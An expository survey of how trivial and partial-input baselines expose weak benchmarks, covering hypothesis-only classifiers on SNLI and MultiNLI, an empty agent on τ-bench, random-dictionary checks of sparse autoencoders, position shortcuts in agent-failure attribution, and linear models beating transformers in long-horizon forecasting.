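# Trivial and random baselines as tests of benchmarks, from language inference to interpretability

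## What is a trivial baseline, and what follows when it scores well?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A trivial baseline is a method that runs on the same tasks but by design lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Examples include a program that answers questions about pictures without receiving the pictures, and a program that always gives the same answer. When a trivial baseline scores well, a high score on that benchmark no longer shows that a system has that ability. Such baselines have exposed weak tests of language understanding, forecasting and causal discovery. They matter at least as much in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where researchers usually have no known correct answers to check a method against.

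### The claim behind a score

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems, scored by how many of a model's answers exactly match the correct ones. People use it mainly to find out whether a model can reason in several steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric and a claim. It borrows the term "construct validity" from psychological testing for the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

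Strictly stated, the link between score and ability is the claim that any system scoring *s* or more has ability A. One counterexample refutes that claim, and a trivial baseline that scores *s* is one because it is built without A. A score of *s* therefore does not require A. The argument is appealing largely because it needs no theory of how any other system works.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent can pass because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The score from doing nothing depends heavily on the mix of tasks.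 *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing satisfies only 5 of the 115 tasks in the benchmark's retail part.

A trivial baseline's score shows only that scores up to that level can be reached without the ability being tested. The empty agent's 38% does not show whether a score of 90% requires knowledge of ticketing rules, or that the GPT-4o agent knows none of them.

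### Why a failed baseline does not clear a benchmark

If the baseline does badly, that rules out only the one shortcut the baseline could use, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is sound.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) illustrate this with a modified version of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They added a code word to each sentence. Code word A in the first sentence with B in the second means entailment, A with F means contradiction, A with D means neutral, and so on through nine combinations. Each code word appears equally often with all three answers, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from the code, while a model that sees both can score 100% with a nine-line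 lookup table, without using the English text.

Real data have milder versions of the same thing. On the original SNLI, a classifier that received only the second sentence reached 70.10% accuracy. Feng and colleagues then gave it the last noun of the first sentence as well, which looks useless to a human reader. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, so with the extra word the classifier solved about 15% of the examples that had looked hard.

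A baseline can also score badly simply because nobody trained it on the benchmark's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave a text-only language model the multiple-choice questions from two visual benchmarks, without the images. Without further training, it scored poorly on both, with 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench. They then trained it on four fifths of each test set's questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been scored. The score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench had many patterns that the model could not have known before this training. For instance, more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2".

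A low baseline is some evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts, and the evidence is stronger the harder the researchers tried to raise the baseline. On the 522 visual reasoning tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the visual material and 6.6% without it. Over three attempts without the visual material, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, which looks much more like lucky guessing than a stable shortcut. This is decent evidence against shortcuts that GPT-6 Astra could find unaided, but it shows little about what a model could learn from the questions and their answers.

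### What the baselines take away

Trivial baselines differ in what they remove, and the thing removed fixes which claim a good score refutes.

Many trivial baselines remove part of the input. These partial-input baselines include the text-only model above and the classifiers that read only half of each language inference problem. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) removes the input in steps, giving models each question complete, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. The model used for such a baseline can still be sophisticated. Without the images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions with pictures. Brown and colleagues found that training on the test set's text added little there, and they attributed the blind score mostly to knowledge from pretraining. On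 *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, models averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, where chance is 25.92%, partly by eliminating options and partly by knowing the subject. These scores show that models can answer many of the questions without the picture, but not that they can do so without expertise. Whether a baseline counts as trivial therefore depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to test.

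Other baselines keep the whole input but use a method too simple to have the ability being tested, such as a linear formula or a rule that counts shared words. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, describe an example from reading comprehension. Some questions are supposed to require facts from several documents, so researchers train a model that can only process each document separately. If it still does well, the questions mostly did not require combining facts across documents.

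Another baseline is an untrained network. The researcher keeps the architecture, draws the weights at random and runs the usual analysis. This is a negative control, a run in which the researcher knows the effect of interest is absent, so any effect the analysis finds is an artefact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the fish's brain that predicted the emotions shown in the photographs.

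The simplest baselines, such as random guessing or the empty agent on τ-bench, don't use the data at all. Benchmark designers nearly always report the guessing rate, but it is the weakest baseline, because a model can beat it just by learning which answer is most common.

### A quiz of 1,000 pictures

If a quiz has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about pictures and the correct answer to 600 of them is "yes", a program that always outputs "yes" scores 60%.

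A baseline can use the first word of each question to guess the answer. Suppose 550 questions begin with "Is", and the answer to 450 of those is "yes". The other 450 begin with "Does", and the answer to 300 of those is "no". The rule "yes to Is, no to Does" gets 450 + 300 = 750 right, or 75%, without using the pictures. Such patterns in the answers are exploitable regularities. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), many questions in early datasets of picture questions could be answered from language alone, and researchers responded by rebalancing the datasets.

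A vision model takes the quiz and scores 80%. Some things do follow. The model is not just saying "yes", and it is not just applying the first-word rule, since it must be right on at least 50 questions that the rule gets wrong. Nor is the five-point lead likely to be luck. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of that difference is at most about two points. (Calculations like this are rarer than they ought to be. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.)

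The model may still not use the pictures at all. The first-word rule is only one text-only rule, and a better one that reads the whole question might also reach 80%. The rule's 75% is only a lower bound on the score that text alone can reach.

We also can't subtract the scores and conclude that 75 points came from the shortcut and 5 from sight. Here are three models that all score 80%.

| Model | Right, of the 750 the rule gets right | Right, of the 250 the rule gets wrong | Total |
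|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| B | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| C | 550 | 250 | 800 |

Model A gives the rule's answer on 950 questions and departs from it, correctly, on 50, so "five points beyond the rule" describes it fairly. Model B is right four times in five whether or not the rule works, as one would expect of a system that looks at every picture, misreads a fifth of them and ignores the first word. All of B's correct answers may come from looking at the pictures, yet subtracting the rule's score from B's credits it with only 5 points. Model C is perfect where the rule fails and mediocre where it works. Subtraction assumes that a model takes the shortcut wherever the shortcut works and adds its real ability on top, but the total scores provide no evidence for this.

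The difference can even be negative for a useful system. A program that gives no answer to the 750 questions the rule gets right, but answers the other 250 correctly, scores 25%. That is fifty points below the rule, yet the two together score 100%. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, met this problem when measuring what a language model's internal representations reveal about parts of speech. They compared the baseline alone with the baseline and the representations combined, so that the model isn't penalized for lacking information the baseline already has.

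The ratio of two scores can mislead when guessing accounts for part of each. The rule's 75% is 94% of the model's 80%, but random guessing gets half the answers right on a yes-or-no test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level from both scores before dividing, which here gives (75 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 83%. The correction can be much larger, as on two visual benchmarks where a model kept 83% and 85% of its accuracy without the image, but only 27% and 66% after subtracting chance.

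The totals don't show which of the three models one has. One can score the model separately on the 250 questions the rule misses. A better test is to change the pictures so that the right answers flip while the questions stay the same, and see whether the model's answers flip too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did the equivalent with text in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 language inference examples likely to contain shortcuts and rewrote the part that the partial-input baseline never receives, so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the flawed data mostly followed the rewrite, with accuracy between 75% and 90% for every kind of label change except neutral to entailment, where it was 42%. A strong baseline shows that a model could ignore the rest of its input, but these models mostly used it.

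### Features, probes and dictionaries

Engineers specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers study the network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. A single neuron, which is one entry in such a vector, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across the whole vector instead.

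A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues use the word for the direction or shape itself. They require it to predict the concept, and pushing the activation along it must also change the network's behaviour accordingly.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell French from English using layer 12, people tend to say that layer 12 represents language. Garg (2026) objects in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score can't be interpreted until we know how well simple inputs already predict the property and how well the full input possibly could. Likewise, an 80% on the quiz is far below the best possible score if the pictures are sharp and a careful human gets 99%, but close to it if they are so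 blurred that nobody could get past 82%.

A probe needs a property that someone has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without being told any. It is a small network that rewrites an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

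The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a code **z** with *m* entries, almost all of them zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit with its own direction **d**ⱼ in the dictionary, and *z*ⱼ sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction **x̂**. In the standard version, training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse. The dictionaries are large; in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, or 32 latents for every number in the activation.

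That training objective does not include any measure of meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that allow a sparse and accurate reconstruction are also the ones the network uses. Checking this would require a list of the network's true features, but no such list exists for a real language model, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*.

One way around this problem is to use a testbed, a model or dataset on which an interpretability method's answers can be scored, often because someone planted the right answer. Chanin uses artificial activations, which are sums of random directions from a set of 16,384. The SAE trains on these sums but not on the directions themselves, and one can then measure how closely its dictionary matches the directions. For real language models, researchers fall back on proxy scores. They ask one language model to describe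 a latent and a second to predict from the description where the latent will fire, or they check whether a probe limited to a handful of latents can still recognise a profession or a language.

Each proxy score is a benchmark in the sense of Bean and colleagues, and the phenomenon it is meant to measure is whether an SAE has found the network's features. These scores are harder to verify than the quiz answers, which anyone can check against the picture, because nobody can look inside Gemma-2-2B to confirm that latent 40,112 is real. Chanin adds that the field advances by small comparisons, with each new SAE design justified by a slightly better proxy score, so a proxy that rewards the wrong thing can mislead a long line of later work.

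Researchers cannot list the true features of a trained network, but they can build a dictionary of random directions and be certain that those directions were not learned. Korznikov and colleagues built such dictionaries, which scored close to fully trained ones on several proxy metrics.

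## How did classifiers that read only half the input solve language inference tests?

SNLI tests natural language inference, in which a system receives one sentence, the premise, and labels a second, the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Researchers cared about this task partly because many others seem to reduce to it. For instance, a good summary contains only sentences that the original text entails.

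The label in a language inference test describes a relation between two sentences, so a system that receives only one of them, the hypothesis, should do little better than guessing. In 2018 two groups of researchers trained such systems on the standard datasets, and on the most popular ones the systems did far better than guessing.

### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

SNLI was the first large English dataset for the task, with about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are captions of photographs from Flickr. The designers showed each caption to crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. The procedure is efficient and keeps the three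 labels almost perfectly balanced. But the workers knew each sentence's label before they wrote it, so the label could shape the wording.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | What the worker did |
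|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Made the description vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Added a motive that the caption leaves open |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Added a negation |

There is nothing wrong with any of these sentences, and all three labels are correct. The trouble starts when thousands of workers in a hurry use the same few tricks, because then the tricks predict the label whatever the premise happens to be. One can measure this for each word with a simple proportion:

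$$p(\text{label}\mid\text{word})=\frac{\text{number of hypotheses with that word and that label}}{\text{number of hypotheses with that word}}$$

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, computed these proportions for SNLI. The word "least" scored 0.90 for entailment, and "because" scored 0.83 for neutral. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, presumably because Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict such a caption is to say the person is asleep. A classifier with these proportions can label the first sentence in the table correctly from the words "at least", without the premise.

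Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines contained one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral hypothesis described puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of a neutral hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the collection with a different example.

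### What the hypothesis-only classifiers scored

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from different genres. Always choosing the most common label scored 35.4% and 35.2% respectively.

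The classifier gets its accuracy by adding up evidence from many words, since even the most telling ones are fairly rare. Entailed hypotheses tend to have generic nouns and vague quantities ("instrument", "some", "various"). Neutral ones tend to have modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "favorite"). Contradictions tend to have negations, "naked", and, because so many of the photographs show dogs, "cat". Length alone is informative too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI is 9 tokens long (a token is roughly a word), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer, probably because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the caption.

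Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, using a neural sentence encoder instead of fastText. Workers wrote hypotheses on request for only two of the datasets. For the other eight, researchers either asked people to label existing pairs or converted the pairs from a dataset for another task.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
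| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.00 | 34.28 |
| MultiNLI (development set, same genres) | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.52 | 35.45 |
| SPR | Conversion | 86.57 | 65.44 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.56 | 60.04 |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.61 | 57.26 |
| FN+ | Conversion | 61.11 | 57.48 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.27 | 85.27 |
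| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| DPR | Conversion | 49.95 | 49.95 |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Workers' habits can explain the gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, but not those on the other four. The most striking result is on SPR, where the hypothesis-only score is higher than the best published score for a system given both sentences (80.6%). Anyone who knows what the words mean can guess without the premise that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Whether using that knowledge counts as cheating depends on what the dataset is for. FN+ contains cruder clues, because its designers made hypotheses by replacing a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often broke the grammar. Of 50 sampled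 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as not entailed, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

On the bottom four datasets, the classifier just predicted the most common label. I would not read much into the result on DPR, a dataset about which noun a pronoun refers to, because the best published system that read both sentences scored 49.5% there. No system had yet found a useful pattern in DPR, whether legitimate or spurious.

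### Patterns that no half of the input reveals

Gururangan and colleagues point out that it is hard to repair a dataset by removing the examples that the classifier solved. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. The remaining examples are also hard only for the classifier used to filter them.

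Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show how much such sorting can miss. For the first, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier sees each hypothesis with all three labels, so it cannot beat chance, while a system given both sentences can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only classifier would immediately expose this trick.

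Their second dataset, the one with the code words, closes that gap. The premise gets one of the codes A, C and E, the hypothesis gets one of B, D and F, and the pair of codes fixes the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

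Every row contains each label once, and so does every column, which is why one code alone is no help. In the language of information theory, if *Y* is the label, *P* the premise code and *H* the hypothesis code, and the nine pairs are equally common,

$$I(Y;P)=I(Y;H)=0,\qquad I(Y;P,H)=\log_2 3\approx 1.58\ \text{bits},$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Each code carries none about the label, and the two together carry all of it.

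In the simplest version, the nine pairs of codes are the whole dataset, for both training and testing. Every partial-input baseline then stays at 33.3%, while a full model can reach 100%. If the codes are added to ordinary SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only classifier gains nothing from them but keeps whatever score it had from the workers' writing habits.

The one-noun experiment on the original SNLI shows how a milder version of code words can arise in a real dataset, where nobody plants them. One test hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and its premise describes a boy smiling at a camera. The hypothesis-only classifier predicted entailment. With the single extra word "camera", it predicted contradiction, which is correct. The most similar training examples pair children smiling at cameras with hypotheses about crying, so "camera" and "crying" together make contradiction likely, although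 neither word settles the label alone.

Feng and colleagues also mention a real case where a baseline's failure misled people. The designers of SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about what happens next, chose its wrong answers to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger language model, then solved the dataset easily from the full input.

### Whether full models take the shortcut

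The success of a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't show that the full-input models on the leaderboard use the same clues. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues scored three strong full-input systems separately on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier, fastText, got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best system scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems "rely heavily" on the clues.

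That conclusion seems too strong. FastText scores zero on the hard part by construction, and any system that ignored the premise would probably do very badly there too, so a score of 72.7% suggests that the system made considerable use of the premise. The gap between the two parts could reflect heavy use of the clues, but the hard examples could also be harder for everyone.

Changing the premise is a more direct test. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise places her in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relies on the hypothesis will repeat its old answer and be wrong. This is roughly what happened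 to a simple word-counting model, which scored 16% on the rewritten SNLI examples even though it received both sentences. RoBERTa, the language model being tested, mostly switched to the new label.

Writing the edits by hand limits such a test to a few hundred examples. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the edits by taking examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replacing each premise with one from another random example. Two random sentences are rarely related, so the right label is almost always neutral after the swap. The score is the share of the model's answers that change, averaged over five random premises.

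How often models changed their answers when given a random premise depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a two-label inference dataset, fine-tuned models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time. On MultiNLI the range was 46.9% to 81.8%, so even the best model kept its answer for about one random premise in five. The strength of a dataset's partial-input clues does not predict these rates well. SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, has strong partial-input clues, but models trained on it changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time.

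Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal the problem at all. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labeled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data, the share of changed answers for one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on the normal development set stayed at 89.3%.

The swap test has weaknesses. A model that only counts shared words would pass it, because random pairs share few words. An unchanged answer also doesn't quite prove that a model ignored the premise, since it could process the new premise, find it unrelated, and wrongly choose contradiction. The test does not work on SNLI, where so many captions are about "a man" or "a woman" that random pairs often seem to describe the same person. In a check of 50 such pairs, neutral was the right label only 70% of the time. The encouraging evidence about SNLI and the discouraging evidence about MultiNLI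 therefore come from different tests, and they don't show that SNLI is the safer dataset.

### Language models repeat the workers' habits

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) replaced SNLI's crowd workers with three language models, giving them the original instructions and a third of the training premises. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 86% on hypotheses from Mistral 7b, 91% on those from Llama-2 and 96% on those from GPT-4, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same premises.

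GPT-4 most often contradicted a premise by saying that the people in it were swimming in a pool. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that two women are swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of the training set's contradictions, or more than a fifth of them. The set has 133,629 pairs, a third of which are contradictions.

GPT-4's hypotheses also share clues with the human ones. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human ones. Bad labels do not explain these results. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. As with the woman on the loading dock, each example can be fine even when patterns across the dataset reveal the labels.

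### Finding an agent's mistake from its position

The same test can be used for any task that should not be solvable from some part of the input alone. In interpretability, that part can be the text a network received, without its activations. Two audits from October 2026 applied the test to benchmarks in which a system reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and must identify the step that caused the failure, a job developers want to automate. There, the partial input can be as little as a step's position in the log.

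Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On three sets of runs by Llama agents, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Every method they tried that used the contents of the log, including GPT-4o, did worse.

The explanation is in how the decisive step is labeled, which involves replaying a run and checking after each step whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. A step put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped too early, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On 38 failures with a decisive step that the replay could confirm, the best position rule scored 44.2%, and random guessing scored 42.5% because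 the runs are so short.

Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that they built this corpus and chose the convention themselves, so the 96% is better evidence of how badly a labelling rule can go wrong than of the state of the field. Position is a weaker clue on Who&When, an existing benchmark with human-annotated labels. On its automatically generated logs, always naming the first step gets 15.9%, while the best published system gets 51.6%. But on its hand-crafted logs, always naming the last step gets 12.1%, which beats the best result in the benchmark's original paper, 8.6%.

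Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the successor, Who&When Pro, whose designers insert an error at a chosen step and let the run continue. A rule that always picks the final or the second-to-last step, whichever works better for each agent system, was right on 51.4% of 6,257 logs, and on 78.8% of those from one system, MathChat.

The position rule was right on only 2 of the 311 logs from another system, ALFAgent, but a different shortcut works on them. The logs record the agent's reasoning at each step, and this reasoning stops at the inserted error because the software that resumes the run doesn't record any. Choosing the last step that has reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time.

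Xu and Gao then tested whether models use this clue by filling the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the ALFAgent labels, lost at most 9 points. Four small models fine-tuned on those labels had scored between 99.7% and 100%, some 41 points above GPT-4.1, but lost between 31 and 99 points after the change. Before fine-tuning, one of these models had lost only 4.5 points from the same change, so the added text is not especially confusing in itself.

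A good baseline score can also come from how a benchmark combines its results. On AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a classifier that reads one step at a time ties with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. When Xu and Gao separate the two kinds of error, the classifier scores 65.7% on inserted errors, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on natural errors, against 54.5%. On Aegis, where the task is to name all the agents at fault, naming every agent scores 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. If only the exact set of agents at fault counts, naming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

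## Why did linear models match transformers at forecasting?

The partial-input baselines in language inference did well with half of each item missing. In long-horizon forecasting, the simple baselines get the complete input but can only add up past values with fixed weights. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared such baselines with five transformers, the type of network that language models use. The baselines did better on all nine standard datasets.

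### Nine datasets and three formulas

A forecasting model receives the last *L* values of a series, called the look-back window, and predicts the next *H*. On most of the standard datasets, *H* is 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. Four of the datasets (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2) record the load and oil temperature of power-grid transformers every hour or every 15 minutes. The others cover the electricity use of 321 customers, traffic at 862 road sensors, German weather, eight exchange rates and US flu cases.

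The main score is the mean squared error over all test windows, where *C* is the number of series:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{CH}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat y_{c,h}-y_{c,h}\right)^2 .$$

Researchers first rescale each series so that its training part has mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting the training average would therefore give a mean squared error of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

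Several transformers had reported large gains on these datasets. But the older methods they beat mostly predicted one step, fed the prediction back in and predicted the next, so their errors piled up. The newer transformers predicted all *H* steps at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the gain came from this difference, so they built the simplest models that also predict everything at once. If **x** is the look-back window and *x*<sub>L</sub> its last value, the three models are

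$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Linear:}\quad & \hat{\mathbf y}=W\mathbf x\\
\text{NLinear:}\quad & \hat{\mathbf y}=W(\mathbf x-x_L\mathbf 1)+x_L\mathbf 1\\
\text{DLinear:}\quad & \hat{\mathbf y}=W_t\,M\mathbf x+W_s(\mathbf x-M\mathbf x).
\end{aligned}$$

Linear has one learned weight for each pair of a past step and a future step, and it uses the same weights for every series in a dataset. NLinear subtracts the last value first and adds it back at the end, which helps when the level of a series has drifted since training. DLinear uses a 25-step moving average to split the window into a trend and a remainder, and gives each its own weight matrix. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) point out in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* that these two matrices combine into one, so Linear can express every forecast that DLinear can. The split only changes how training finds the weights.

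### The margins

These are some of the forecast errors over the next 96 steps from Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Lower is better, and the last column gives the errors of a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
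| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.379 | 0.672 | 1.214 |

FEDformer was generally the strongest transformer, but the best of the three linear models beat it in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, usually by 20% to 50%. To predict 720 steps, FEDformer uses about 20.7 million parameters and DLinear uses about 140,000.

The linear models received 336 past steps and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths to show each kind of model at its best, since the transformers' accuracy mostly stayed the same or got worse with longer windows. The choice affects the result on ETTh1, where Linear has an error of 0.400 when it also receives 96 steps, and FEDformer beats it at every horizon. On Exchange, Linear still wins with 96 steps, with an error of 0.084 against FEDformer's 0.148.

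### Scrambling the order of the input

The order of the values should matter a great deal in a time series. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the models used this order by randomly shuffling the steps in the look-back window and, in a separate test, swapping its two halves. The table gives the average rise in error across the four horizons.

| Model | Exchange, shuffled | Exchange, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
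|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.26% | 46.81% | 81.06% | 4.78% |
| FEDformer | −0.09% | 0.20% | 73.28% | 3.44% |
| Autoformer | 0.09% | 1.12% | 56.91% | 0.46% |
| Informer | −0.12% | −0.18% | 1.98% | 0.18% |

On Exchange, the transformers did equally well with shuffled input, so they were not using its order. Linear did use the order, but even with shuffled input it had a lower error at every horizon than any of the transformers had with the correct order.

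The results were more mixed on ETTh1, where input order again had little effect on Informer but affected FEDformer and Autoformer almost as much as it did Linear. Swapping the halves of the input had only a small effect. Half a window is a whole number of days, so every value keeps its time of day after the swap. Linear's forecasts on ETTh1 therefore seem to depend mainly on the daily cycle, and hardly at all on which day came last.

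Some later transformers pass this test. In *tsGT*, Kuciński, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2024) trained a general-purpose transformer to predict a series digit by digit, much as a language model predicts text. Shuffling the input raised the model's average absolute error on Electricity from 0.057 to 0.283. With the input in the correct order, the model beat DLinear on Electricity, Traffic and Weather, and roughly tied with DLinear on ETTm2. But it predicted only 24 steps ahead, so these results do not carry over directly to horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

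### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for a linear model beating transformers, and each has turned out to be partly right. A weighted sum may capture all the patterns in the data. The transformers may have been badly designed, in which case a better one would win. Or the evaluation may have hidden real differences between the models.

Bad design is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in stages, first replacing its attention layers with linear ones, then removing most of the other components, and finally leaving a single linear layer. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the error fell at each stage, from 0.865 to 0.613, 0.454 and 0.400, so the added components were making the forecasts worse. A shortage of training data doesn't seem to explain this, since FEDformer's error on Traffic went down slightly when they trained it on only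 one year of data.

PatchTST, a transformer from 2023, takes short runs of consecutive values as its input units instead of single time steps, and handles each series separately, as Linear does. Its published error on Traffic at 96 steps is 0.367, compared with 0.410 for DLinear and 0.587 for FEDformer. Its error is also lower than DLinear's on Electricity (0.130 against 0.140) and Weather (0.152 against 0.176), while both score 0.375 on ETTh1.

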